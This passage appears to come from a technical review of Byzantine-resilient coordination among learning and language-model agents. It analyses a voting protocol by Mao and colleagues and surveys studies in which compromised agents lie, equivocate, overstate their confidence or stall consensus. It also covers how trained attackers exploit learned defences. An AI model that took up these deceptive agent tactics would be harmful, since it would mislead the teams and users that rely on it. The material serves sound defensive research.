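The factor of three is slightly too high. An attacker can name three targets in a third of its messages each only if it splits its messages exactly equally among them, and the formula already covers a target named in exactly a third. The same argument therefore gives 2t/λ, or four targets in the example.

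Sampling is also unnecessary in a group of this size. Each agent could read all 42 of a sender's messages instead of drawing 500 samples from them, and accept a target only if more than half name it. Attackers that alter the copies they forward can add at most t messages to the count. If t/N is below one sixth, each attacker can then influence at most two targets, with no probability of error. Sampling saves work only when the group has more members than q. (This alternative and the smaller factor are not in the preprint.)

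The proof has a gap. It assumes that a target can fail only if more than λ attackers influence the first vote on it, which is true if fewer than k agents are willing. But if k + λ − 1 agents are willing, each needs only one false vote to pass the first count. The defence shuffles only the first vote, so afterwards the attackers can again tell different agents different things. If λ is below t, they can split the group and keep the remainder in, as they did with agents 1 and 2 above. The argument for Theorem 2 therefore covers false coordination but not every kind of mis-coordination.

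### Choosing between targets

An agent may be able to help with more than one target. If it commits to one that fails, another that needed its help may fail too. Mao and colleagues therefore consider which targets a group should pursue, given each target's reward, the number of agents it needs and the agents available for it.

They show that this problem includes set packing, a classic computer science problem that asks whether a list of sets contains a given number of sets that don't overlap. Suppose all rewards are equal and each target has exactly as many available agents as it needs. Two targets are then compatible only if they share no agents, so finding the most compatible targets means finding the most sets that don't overlap.

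Set packing is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Mao and colleagues overstate this when they write that there is no efficient algorithm, since nobody has proved that. The difficulty matters only for large problems. With ten targets, a computer can check all 1,024 possible combinations.

For larger problems, the proposed greedy rule goes through the targets from the highest reward to the lowest, accepts each one for which enough agents are still free, and assigns it as many as it needs. The printed algorithm adds these agents to the list of accepted targets instead of the list of occupied agents, so taken literally it could assign the same agent twice.

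The rule always achieves at least 1/k_max of the best possible total value. Each accepted target occupies at most k_max agents, and each of those agents serves at most one target in the best solution. Accepting a target therefore displaces at most k_max targets from the best solution, none worth more than the accepted one.

The greedy rule can do nearly that badly. Suppose every target needs three agents. One target is worth 10 points and can use agents 1, 2 and 3. Three others are worth 9 points each and can use agents 1, 4 and 5; agents 2, 6 and 7; and agents 3, 8 and 9, respectively. The greedy rule takes the 10-point target, which leaves each of the others one agent short, so it earns 10 points instead of 27.

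When all sets count equally, an algorithm by Cygan, cited in *Asymptotically Optimal Hardness for k-Set Packing and k-Matroid Intersection* (Lee, Svensson and Thiery, 2024), comes within a factor of (k + 1)/3 of the best solution. For sets of four, that guarantees about 60% of the maximum, compared with the greedy rule's 25%. Lee and colleagues prove that for large k no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor better than about k/12, unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP. The greedy guarantee is therefore within a constant factor of the best anyone can expect.

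Attackers are a bigger problem for the greedy rule than its running time. The rule assigns exactly k agents to a target, so attackers can block every target it selects by voting no. To be sure of acting on a target, the group would have to assign it at least k + t benign agents without knowing which agents are benign. The agents also need identical lists of who is available, or they will work out different assignments. Interactive consistency would give them those lists where the classic conditions hold, but they could then use the lists to decide whether to act and skip the voting protocol.

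## Simulations with learning agents and sensors

The theorems start from a given set of willing agents, but in practice agents have to work out for themselves when an opportunity is worth pursuing. Mao and colleagues therefore combined the voting protocol with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together to earn a shared reward. They then trained attackers to harm these agents as much as possible. In a separate simulation, they used the protocol to share a target's position across a network of sensors.

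### Learning when to propose

Each agent sees only part of its simulated world. At every step, it uses what it has seen and done so far to estimate the future reward from each possible move. If proposing a joint action has the highest estimate, the agent becomes willing and takes part in the vote.

Mao and colleagues trained the estimates with QMIX, a standard method that adjusts all the agents' estimates together according to the team's reward. A predator learns to propose a hunt only when it is near the prey, because proposals made elsewhere waste a step. The designer, however, fixes the voting rule by setting the thresholds k and k + t in advance, and so must know how many agents the task needs and how many may be compromised.

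The agents also need a specific target to vote on. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol works only in tasks that have one, and they leave other reinforcement-learning tasks to future research.

### Training the attackers last

In the test, the agents first learn with no attackers present. The experimenters then freeze the agents' behaviour and train the attackers' messages to minimise the team's performance. The robustness percentage is the team's performance with these attackers divided by its performance with none. Mao and colleagues call this zero-shot robustness because the agents have never encountered the attackers before.

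The test gives the attackers a large advantage. They train against the voting protocol for 500,000 to ten million steps, depending on the game, and the agents cannot change their behaviour in response.

There are four games, and all of them require several agents to act at the same moment:

- In predator-prey, predators must catch a prey together. The prey stand still, which makes the game easier to learn.
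- In Hallway, agents must arrive at a destination simultaneously.
- In 4bane_vs_1hM, a scenario in the video game StarCraft II, three exploding units called banelings must hit an enemy together. Otherwise it heals itself and they can no longer kill it.
- In 3z_vs_1r, which Mao and colleagues created in the same video game, two close-range fighters called zealots must attack a roach together. The roach shoots from a distance, so if they fail to coordinate, it kills them one after another.

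The table gives the robustness percentages. Their standard deviations are at most 5.4 percentage points for the voting protocol but reach about 20 points for two of the rival methods, AME and ADMAC. A dash means the agents never learned the game properly, so their robustness was not tested.

| Game | n | k | t | Voting protocol | Recursive training | AME | ADMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
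| Predator-prey, one prey | 4 | 2 | 1 | 96.1% | 0% | 62.4% | 25.6% |
| Predator-prey, two prey | 5 | 2 | 1 | 97.9% | 3.7% | 42.6% | 14.0% |
| Predator-prey, four prey | 20 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 79.3% | – |
| Predator-prey, one prey | 20 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 16.5% | 100% | 54.1% |
| Hallway | 3 | 2 | 1 | 96.7% | 0% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Hallway | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100% | – | 13.1% | 7.4% |
| 4bane_vs_1hM | 4 | 3 | 1 | 98.4% | 20.4% | 92.9% | 64.5% |
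| 3z_vs_1r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 51.5% | 6.2% | – | – |

The voting agents kept at least 96% of their performance in seven of the eight settings, but lost almost half of it in the eighth, 3z_vs_1r. The strongest competing method, AME, matched the voting protocol in one setting with 20 predators and came close in 4bane_vs_1hM, but performed very poorly in Hallway.

### Why the rival methods did worse

In recursive training, the agents train against the current attackers, then the attackers train against the updated agents, and the cycle repeats. The method comes from *Mis-Spoke or Mis-Lead*, a 2022 paper by Wanqi Xue and colleagues. Mao and colleagues tested only this part of the paper's approach, because the code was not public and they considered another part unrealistic, since it assumes that attackers add only a little noise to messages. They attribute the poor results to the method's purpose,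 which is to adapt to attackers rather than to withstand unfamiliar ones. When training stops, the agents have a defence against the last attackers they met, but the test uses new ones.

In AME, a method by Sun et al., each agent considers several random subsets of its incoming messages. According to the AAMAS abstract by Mao and colleagues, the agent follows the majority of these subsets. They suspect that the method fails when more than one action could win the majority, because attackers can then choose between them.

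There may be a more basic reason, which they do not discuss. AME protects each agent's decision separately, but in these games the decisions have to match. Suppose it takes three predators to catch the prey, and three are nearby. If the messages leave one of them almost undecided about whether to attack, a few lies can persuade it to stay out while the other two attack. A single vote with a fixed threshold fails in the same way.

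ADMAC, from a 2024 paper by Lebin Yu and colleagues, estimates how reliable each message is and reduces the influence of those that look harmful. Its estimator learns from particular kinds of attack. The original paper tested it only against minor disturbances, according to Mao and colleagues, whereas the attackers in these simulations could send anything.

All three methods also start with less information than the voting protocol. The protocol has the number of agents each task needs built in, while the methods have to learn it from the rewards. The voting agents exchange only yes-or-no votes, but the code that Mao and colleagues adapted for the experiments lets agents learn what to say to each other, which probably gives attackers more to exploit.

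The training times also differ. In the larger Hallway setting, the attackers trained for 500,000 steps against the voting protocol and for five million against AME. Mao and colleagues say they chose the times so that learning had converged. That is a reasonable rule, but it means some methods faced attackers with more training than others.

A classic agreement protocol would have been a more informative baseline. All eight settings satisfy both N ≥ 3t + 1 and n ≥ k + t, so agents could use interactive consistency and act on k + t votes with no risk of mis-coordination. That takes two rounds with one attacker and three with two, while the voting protocol in these simulations can take five rounds after the first broadcast. This comparison is not in the preprint. The results show that agents with a suitable voting rule can withstand attacks that defeat several learned defences, but not that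 agents need this particular rule. The simulations also don't test the rule in the range where it has an advantage over unsigned classic protocols, because at most a quarter of the agents are compromised in any setting.

### How much a high score proves

A low score in this test is conclusive because the attackers have found an attack that works, but a high score only means that they did not find one.

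The best attack on the voting protocol is hard to discover by trial and error. It works only if the group is a vulnerable size, the votes leave the right number of agents in, and the attackers guess the last round correctly. With five equally likely last rounds, even an otherwise perfect attack fails four times out of five, so an attacker that learns from rewards may well learn not to repeat it.

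The scores of 96% to 100% are also better than the 80% safety per vulnerable vote that Theorem 1 can guarantee with five rounds, probably because few votes are vulnerable. In the two settings with 20 benign predators, four or six willing ones are enough to keep the attackers from disrupting a hunt, and the map is small and the prey stationary. Mao and colleagues say that the protocol with the full margin does not always succeed on a larger map, which they used only to compare different margins.

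Training without attackers may have the same effect. Mao and colleagues do not specify what the t agents do before they are compromised. If they are silent, every successful vote in training needs k + t votes from benign agents, so the agents learn to gather in groups that are too large to split. That would be a benefit of combining the protocol with learning. But for groups that large, a single vote with a threshold of k + t works just as well, and the experiments do not compare against one.

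The robustness percentage also doesn't measure mis-coordination directly. A score of 97% could mean that attackers blocked three hunts in a hundred, which is safe, or that they sent predators out alone, which the protocol should prevent. And because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how much a group earns. If a group is so cautious that it earns one point when it could have earned ten, it still scores 100% as long as it earns one point under attack.

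### The zealots

Like the smaller Hallway setting, 3z_vs_1r has three benign agents, one attacker and a task that needs two agents. Yet the voting agents kept 96.7% of their performance in Hallway and only 51.5% in 3z_vs_1r. With these numbers, a vote is certain to succeed only if all three benign agents are willing. The voting agents probably did worse in 3z_vs_1r because zealots under fire cannot wait for the third agent to be willing, as agents in Hallway can.

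Mao and colleagues designed the game to be difficult, because Zealots do best by attacking with as few agents as possible, but resisting false votes requires more agents. The researchers present the game as a benchmark for future methods and do not analyse what went wrong in individual battles.

Two explanations fit the protocol. Once the roach has killed one zealot, the two survivors need the attacker's vote to reach three, so the attacker can block them for the rest of the battle. Alternatively, the attacker may exploit moments when only two zealots are willing, each of which gives it about a one in five chance of sending one in alone. If this happens three times on the way to the roach, the attacker has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking would call for a lower margin, and splitting the zealots would call for more rounds, but we cannot tell from the ratio of returns which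 is responsible.

### Sharing a target's position

In the sensor simulation, which involves no learning, several sensors track a moving target whose position is a single number, such as its distance along a road. A sensor close enough to the target gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the position. All the sensors should end up with the same, correct belief about the target's position, even if some of them send false messages.

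The algorithm of Mao and colleagues repeats three steps:

1. A sensor that detects the target rounds its reading to one of a fixed set of positions, so that small errors don't cause disagreements.
2. If the result differs from its current belief, it starts a vote on the new position among its neighbours, with k = 1 and λ = 1.
3. Any neighbour that changes its belief starts a vote in its own neighbourhood, and this continues until nobody has anything new to propose.

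By Theorem 4, the correct position reaches every sensor if no neighbourhood that holds a vote contains more than one attacker, at least two adjacent sensors observe the new position, and each neighbourhood contains more than three agents. This follows because only a correct position can win a vote, each sensor changes its belief at most once per time step, and the network is connected, so the position spreads to every sensor and updates then stop.

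False positions fail because an agent needs k + λ = 2 votes to stay in, and a single attacker can supply only one. A true position has two observers, whose votes the attacker can't remove. If it had only one, the attacker could supply the missing second vote to some neighbours and withhold it from others.

The hidden last round has no effect here, because mis-coordination cannot occur when k = 1. The sensors also depart from the definition of the imperfect problem, which allows only willing agents to act, because even sensors that have never detected the target must adopt its position. Mao and colleagues do not explain how the votes are counted.

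Rounding does not fully solve the problem of inaccurate readings either. If sensors round to the nearest metre and the target is at 4.5 metres, one may read 4.4 and report 4 while its neighbour reads 4.6 and reports 5. Each position then has one honest vote, and the attacker can add a second to either. Theorem 4 must therefore mean that two adjacent sensors report the same rounded position.

Before sensors can vote, they must also agree on which position they are voting on and which sensors take part. Mao and colleagues leave this to protocols for the classic problem. With one attacker and unsigned messages, those protocols need at least four agents, which matches the "more than three" in Theorem 4, although the proof does not make this connection. But sensors that can run a classic protocol could use it to share their readings and then accept any position that at least two of them report,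 which would make the voting protocol unnecessary.

In the simulation, the sensors' average belief follows the target as it moves, and the standard deviation between sensors is almost zero. Mao and colleagues contrast this with a row of sensors that pass on the reports they receive. One attacker in the row can replace the true position with a false one and cut off every sensor beyond the attacker. The example shows that the sensors need some protection, but a simple rule requiring two matching reports could provide it.

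### Attacks while agents are still learning

The agents in these simulations either learn with no attackers present or do not learn at all, but robots that keep learning while they work may face attackers the whole time. Other researchers have studied this case in networks where each agent sees only its own reward and has to find out from its neighbours how the whole team is doing. Each agent estimates the team's performance with a set of numbers, which it regularly averages with its neighbours' numbers.

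Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) proved in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* that one malicious agent can take over such a team. It only has to skip the averaging, and it doesn't need to equivocate. If two agents start at 0 and keep averaging with a third that always stays at 10, they both end up at 10. In the learning problem, the stubborn agent's numbers describe its own reward, so all the others learn to maximize that reward instead of the team's.

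The usual defence is to discard extreme values, as in the approximate agreement method by Dolev and colleagues. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) developed a version for attackers that can send different messages to different neighbours and act as they please. An honest agent reduces each neighbour's message to a single number, discards the H highest and H lowest, and averages the rest, where H is the largest number of attackers that any honest agent has as neighbours.

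This works if the network is "(2H + 1)-robust", meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. This ensures that discarding 2H values can't cut both groups off. The honest agents then learn a policy close to a local optimum for the team, provided the attackers' behaviour eventually settles down. They may not reach the optimum, because attackers can still bias the average with lies that are not extreme enough to be discarded. The optimum is also only the best the team can do with the attackers present, which may be poor if their actions do a lot of damage.

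Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove this remaining bias by having agents relay their neighbours' messages. If attackers can corrupt one transmission per step, two agents that exchange information need three separate routes between them, each either a direct link or a relay through a shared neighbour. An agent accepts a message when two copies match. Attackers can spoil only one route, so at least two true copies arrive and no two false copies can match. Pairs of agents without three routes must have none at all, or attackers could cause messages between them to be accepted in only one direction.

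Lee and Panagou prove that, under these conditions, estimates with a simple linear form converge to the same values as they would without attacks. They also simulated ten agents that learn to form a circle around a landmark. With one or two corrupted transmissions per step, the agents received as much reward under Lee and Panagou's method as under the original method without attacks, and less under two methods that discard extreme values. These agents used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

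The stronger result relies on a weaker attacker. Lee and Panagou assume that all agents are honest and only the links between them are unreliable. A compromised agent that lied to all its neighbours would corrupt a transmission to each. Every agent in their simulated networks has more neighbours than the permitted number of corrupted transmissions, so a single such agent would exceed the limit, though they don't work out this case. The voting protocol instead allows a compromised agent to lie to everyone, but assumes that messages between benign agents always arrive unaltered.

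### When actions are compromised too

Mao and colleagues' attackers can lie, but they can't harm the team through their actions. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study almost the reverse case, in which attackers do harm through their actions. A central controller plans every agent's move, so the agents don't need to vote. But an unknown, fixed group of compromised agents sees the plan and can change its own moves before the team acts. The controller observes the reward and the new state, but not the moves the agents actually made.

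Sun and Wang call this a Byzantine team MDP, where MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made in steps. They separate two ways in which a team can fall short over K attempts. Let v* be the highest average return that any policy can guarantee against the worst attack. In attempt i, the team's policy guarantees only Wᵢ, and its expected return under the attack that actually takes place is mᵢ. Then

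- return regret is the sum of v* − mᵢ over all attempts,
- the response gap is the sum of mᵢ − Wᵢ, and
- security regret is the sum of v* − Wᵢ, which equals return regret plus the response gap.

The response gap can't be negative, because no actual attack is more harmful than the worst one. But it can be large without the team being able to tell.

A simple example proves this. Agent 1 is honest, agent 2 is compromised, and each plays 0 or 1. The team earns a point if agent 2 plays 0 or if agent 1 plays the safe move, which is 0 in one version of the game and 1 in the other. The attacker always has agent 2 play 0, so the team earns a point every time, whatever agent 1 does. The team's return regret is zero, but it never learns which move is safe. If the attacker switched to 1, the team would score only when agent 1 happened to play the safe move.

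Any move that is safe in one version is unsafe in the other, so over 100 attempts the security regrets in the two versions add up to 100. The expected security regret is therefore 50 or more in at least one version. This holds for every learning method, even one designed with the knowledge that agent 2 is compromised.

Mao and colleagues' test is less exposed to this problem, because it trains the attackers to do harm. But the percentages in their table still measure returns under the attacks that the attackers happened to learn. A worse attack can only lower them, so each percentage is an upper limit on what the agents would keep against the worst possible attackers. Theorem 1 does provide a worst-case limit, but for the outcome of a single vote, not for the return from a whole game. (Sun and Wang do not discuss the voting protocol.)

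Sun and Wang also give a learning method whose return regret grows roughly with the square root of K, so the average regret per attempt shrinks towards zero. If the attackers always use the worst available attack, the response gap is zero and the policies become secure as well. An attacker can therefore leave a team more vulnerable by holding back during training. The method must solve a difficult optimization problem before each attempt, and Sun and Wang do not show that a computer can do this efficiently.

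The team's score also depends on what the attackers know in advance. Suppose the team earns a point only if agent 1's move differs from the attacker's. An attacker that sees agent 1's move first can copy it every time, so the team earns nothing. If both must move at the same time, agent 1 can choose its move by tossing a fair coin, and the team earns a point half the time, whatever the attacker does. The voting protocol likewise relies on hiding the last round from the attackers.

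## Experiments with language-model agents

In the simulations with learning agents, ordinary software ran the votes, so no agent could miscount. But Mao and colleagues write that general-purpose agents could adopt the protocol without extra development, through "simple prompt instructions". Agents that get the instructions wrong count towards t, so the protocol still works as long as there are few of them.

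The preprint reports no experiments with language models, and nobody appears to have published a test of the voting protocol on them since. A direct test would give the agents the rules, let attackers send conflicting messages to different agents, and count the runs that end in mis-coordination. It would also record how often agents break the rules when there are no attackers, because those mistakes use up part of the fault tolerance t.

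Researchers have instead tested whether language models can reach agreement when they know the goal but must work out their own method. Most of these experiments require every honest agent to settle on the same number or answer, the classic condition rather than the k-or-none one. They are still the closest available evidence on how such agents behave when some of them lie.

### A hunt that needs everyone

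The closest test of joint action is a stag hunt, a standard game about the risk of relying on others. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four language models play it in five-round games. In each round, every player broadcasts one word and then chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. A player who hunts a hare always earns 3 points. Players who hunt the stag earn 10 points each if all four do so, and nothing otherwise. The coordination threshold is therefore four, and a player who hunts the stag in a smaller group gives up the 3 points a hare would have earned.

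Without an attacker, all four players hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. El Mir and colleagues then added an attacker that always announced "stag" and hunted a hare. No stag hunt could now succeed, so the three honest players would have done best to stay out. In the first round, they still chose the stag 98% of the time, understandably, since nobody had lied yet. But they kept mis-coordinating, in the terms of the imperfect problem, choosing the stag 43% of the time in the second round and 38% in the fifth, although every player could see the full history of the game.

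Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on the stag for good after the first betrayal and earned 2.42 points per round, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying and earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues describe these as stable types that go with the model family, but GPT-4o's behavior varied with group size. It gave up for good in all 27 of its games in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six.

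The wording of the prompt also mattered. In games without attackers, El Mir and colleagues arranged the players in a ring, so that each saw only its two neighbours' messages. The group succeeded in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained this arrangement and in every round when it didn't. The researchers suggest that the explanation made the agents worry about players whose messages they couldn't see. However, the prompt without the explanation also left out the number of players, and groups given that prompt did better even when everyone could see every message (100% against 70%). The results therefore don't show how much each change contributed.

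These agents had no protocol to follow. The voting protocol, set to tolerate one attacker, would have required five votes from a group of four, so no agent would ever have hunted the stag. That is the right result when an attacker is present, but it would also have prevented all the hunts that succeeded when there was no attacker.

### Agreeing on a number

Agreeing on a number ought to be easier, because no agent loses anything by accepting another's number. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a random starting number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent broadcast a number with a short justification, read the others' messages and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as "valid consensus" if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started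 with it.

The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open models. With no attackers at all, only 41.6% of runs ended in valid consensus, 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. (The paper reports 600 of these runs, although 25 runs for each of its twelve combinations of model, group size and prompt would make only 300.)

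The larger model reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs when its prompt warned that attackers might be present, and in 75.4% when its prompt said that every agent was honest. It also needed about half as many rounds with the second prompt. Berdoz and colleagues describe this as the effect of mentioning attackers, but they compared a warning with a reassurance. A prompt that didn't raise the subject might produce results anywhere in between. Instructions for the voting protocol could avoid mentioning attackers by stating the threshold as a number, without explaining what the extra votes are for.

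Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four attackers to eight honest agents using the larger model. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate. The honest agents rarely settled on a wrong number but mostly ran out of time, even though the attackers could not equivocate (send different messages to different agents).

The instructions probably account for some of this stalling. They told the attackers that reaching the deadline without agreement was a win and that voting to continue was usually best. The honest agents' instructions were contradictory. One rule required *all* agents to propose the same value to win, while a later passage required this only of the honest ones. An agent that took the first version literally would refuse to stop as long as an attacker disagreed. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one attack strategy and one family of models.

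For the imperfect problem, running out of time is the milder failure. If no decision means no action, the group loses an opportunity but no agent acts alone. The voting protocol can't stall like this because the randomizer, not the agents, ends the vote.

The task is also much easier for software than these results suggest. Since nobody can equivocate, all agents hold the same list of numbers after one round. If each of them takes the smallest number on the list, they agree immediately, and without attackers the result is always valid. With attackers, the honest agents would still agree, but no rule could guarantee a valid result. If all the numbers are different, whichever one the group picks might be an attacker's. (Neither point is in the paper.)

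### Filtering the numbers in code

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used a similar game but counted agreement on any number as a success. They put 15 honest agents in a fully connected group with a growing number of attackers. All of them ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. Each honest agent saw only the numbers from the previous round and was advised to move towards the bulk of them.

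With 15 honest agents, the classic condition N ≥ 3t + 1 holds for up to seven attackers, so a suitable protocol could guarantee agreement. The language models often failed with far fewer attackers than that. None of the 30 runs with six attackers succeeded, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With two attackers, the success rate ranged from 20% to 70% across sets of ten runs, and extra rounds did not consistently help. These sets are too small to show more than the general pattern.

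Anand and Pappas then placed a filter between the agents. Before an agent sees the numbers, ordinary software discards the t highest and the t lowest, as in the method for approximate agreement by Dolev and colleagues. The language model chooses its next number from what is left. This raised the success rate to about 100%, over 30 runs for each number of attackers. The result is strong evidence of a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the method always works, because 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true rate of about 89%. The theorem for the original method doesn't guarantee success here either, because it assumes that agents average the remaining numbers by a fixed rule.

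The filter kept working even with more than seven attackers. Anand and Pappas explain that their attackers were easy to filter out because each was instructed to pull the group towards high or low numbers, which the filter removes, and none knew about the filter. They warn that subtler attackers could evade it by proposing numbers within the range the honest agents propose.

A further test suggests that the filter does more than remove false numbers. Anand and Pappas set it to discard six numbers at each end when there were zero, two or four attackers. All 30 runs succeeded, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% without the filter. The runs with no attackers had no false numbers to remove, but discarding twelve of fifteen numbers leaves only about three from the middle, so the agents had little left to disagree about. The software could have settled the remaining choice by taking the middle number.

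In a sparser network, the filter made little difference as long as the network met the theoretical condition for tolerating the attackers. Agents without the filter already agreed in most of those runs.

### Agreeing on an answer

Several research groups apply ideas from Byzantine agreement to questions that have a correct answer. This changes the problem, because an agent can do a sum by itself, while a general can't work out alone whether the others will attack. A capable agent that ignored all the others would be right no matter how many of them were compromised.

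This helps to explain the claim in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that its method tolerates six faulty agents out of seven (85.7%). Each agent attaches a confidence score to its answer, which is either the model's own estimate or the output of a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

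In a fully connected group with the classifier, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14% to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. With the models' own estimates, it rose from 70% to 90% on mathematics but only from 26% to 30% on safety.

The six "Byzantine" agents, however, were weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside one GPT-4o-mini, rather than liars. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per task, picked because strong models usually got them right and weak ones didn't. Even so, if 70% of the seven agents' initial mathematics answers were right, the weak agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. The results show that confidence can help a group find its best member, but not that a group can withstand six attackers. The one-third limit concerns a different problem, so the results don't contradict it.

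An attacker can also lie about its confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested Zheng's method against an attacker that repeated a weak model's answers and claimed complete certainty. The group had four strong agents, two weak ones and this attacker. After the agents exchanged answers, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50% on 100 mathematics problems and from 85% to 17% on 30 common-sense questions.

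Their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders report about themselves. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It scores its own answer and every answer it receives, using its own language model.
2. It considers the answers that score lower than its own and discards up to F of them, starting with the worst. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours it expects.
3. It writes a new answer with the help of those that remain.

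In the same two tests, the strong agents' accuracy barely changed, from 81% to 78% and from 83% to 82%. Lee and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, with four honest agents and three attackers on competition mathematics. The honest agents answered every question correctly before they communicated. Afterwards, their accuracy fell to 10% with Zheng's method and to 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus. Self-Anchored Consensus therefore prevented most of the damage, but the agents would have done better by not listening to each other.

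Self-Anchored Consensus mathematically guarantees that a reliable agent keeps no answer that scores below the worst-scoring answer from another reliable agent. It does not guarantee that the remaining answers are correct, so it is little help if the agent scores answers poorly. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may discard the correct answers and keep its own mistake. They also tested only one kind of attacker, in groups of seven and nine. Later researchers have begun to use more capable attackers. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) trains an attacker against a model of the group it is trying to mislead.

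Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, separate the agents that write answers from those that judge them. In their system, DecentLLMs, several workers answer a question independently. Evaluators give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as logical consistency, and share their scores through a broadcast protocol that prevents them from sending different scores to different peers. Software then combines the scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which a few extreme scores can't move far. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

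DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods in which the agents vote on one leader's proposal. Jo and Park did not run the two voting methods in full. They assumed that the leader's answer would be of middling rank, just good enough to win the vote, so a leader with a better answer would have narrowed the gap.

The researchers also tested one question with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of dishonest ones, which gave full marks to a bad answer and none to the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators but chose the bad answer with seven, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority. The honest evaluators also made mistakes in this example, giving one wrong answer 83 points and a correct one 56.

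### Who counts the votes

These systems divide the work between the model and software in different ways. In the game by Berdoz and colleagues, the model decides which number to propose and when to stop. Anand and Pappas use software to remove some of the numbers, and Jo and Park use it to combine the scores. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes Aegean, a system that gives software more of the work. An explicit algorithm elects a leader, numbers the rounds and determines how many agents must respond, while the models work on the task itself.

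Designers could divide up the voting protocol in the same way. The model would decide only whether the agent is willing, and software would send the votes, compare each count with k + t and wait for the randomizer. If the model hallucinated a prey, the agent could still cast a false vote, but it couldn't miscount votes or send different votes to different agents.

This would make much of the protocol unnecessary if the models' own mistakes were the only danger. Without equivocation, a single vote with a threshold of k + t is enough. The extra rounds are useful only against an intruder that controls what an agent's software sends, and such an intruder could bypass the honest software anyway. (This division of the protocol is an inference and not a proposal by Mao and colleagues.)

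If the model has to run the protocol from a prompt, it can make a mistake in every round. An agent with a 1% chance of miscounting in each round would have about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake over ten rounds, and about 18% over twenty. More rounds make it harder for attackers to guess which is the last, but they also produce more faulty agents.

The real error rate is unknown. Comparing a count with a threshold is much simpler than negotiating over a number, and current models are far more capable than Llama-3.2-3B. The failures of small models that had to improvise are therefore weak evidence against giving a strong model an exact rule. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models could recall a standard agreement protocol, but their first attempt to devise one for a problem without a published solution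 often failed. Agents using the voting protocol would have the easier task of following written rules.

### How many failures a group can absorb

Whether "few" agents fail depends on the size of the group and the task. Suppose ten agents have a task that needs four. The condition n ≥ k + t then allows three failures. If each agent fails independently 10% of the time, more than three fail in about 1.3% of votes. At a failure rate of 20%, this happens in about 12%. (These figures, and the others in this example, are illustrations and come from none of the studies.)

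Halving the agents' failure rate therefore makes the group more than nine times less likely to exceed the limit. But these figures assume that there is no attacker. If an intruder has taken over one of the ten agents, the group can tolerate only two failures among the other nine. The chance of exceeding the limit then rises to about 5% at the lower failure rate and 26% at the higher one.

Beyond the limit, the proof no longer applies. The vote may still go right, because an agent that miscounts at random is less dangerous than one that lies strategically.

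### When the agents fail together

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in this example. Ten copies of the same model with the same instructions are likely to misunderstand the same sentence. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a simple formula for failures that are partly shared:

(1 − ρ) · P + ρ · p,

where p is the failure rate of one agent, P is the chance that too many agents fail if their failures are independent, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures. In effect, all the agents share one fate with probability ρ, and otherwise they fail independently. For the group of ten, the chance that more than three fail is as follows:

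| Failure rate of each agent | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.5 | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 20% | 12.1% | 16.0% | 20% |

Adding more copies doesn't solve the problem when their failures are correlated. On the same task, a group of 20 can tolerate eight failures. At a failure rate of 10%, more than eight copies would fail in less than one in 10,000 votes if failures were independent, but in 5% of votes if the correlation were 0.5.

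*The Six Sigma Agent* incorrectly presents the formula as an upper limit. If four of the ten agents, chosen at random, fail together in a quarter of votes and none fail otherwise, each agent still fails only 10% of the time, but the group exceeds its fault limit in 25% of votes. For the same number of individual failures, a fault that affects just enough agents to exceed that limit can spoil more votes than one that affects them all.

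In experiments, language models share many of their errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of a model observe a teammate and judge what it was thinking. With Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4-mini, the factor was 3.5.

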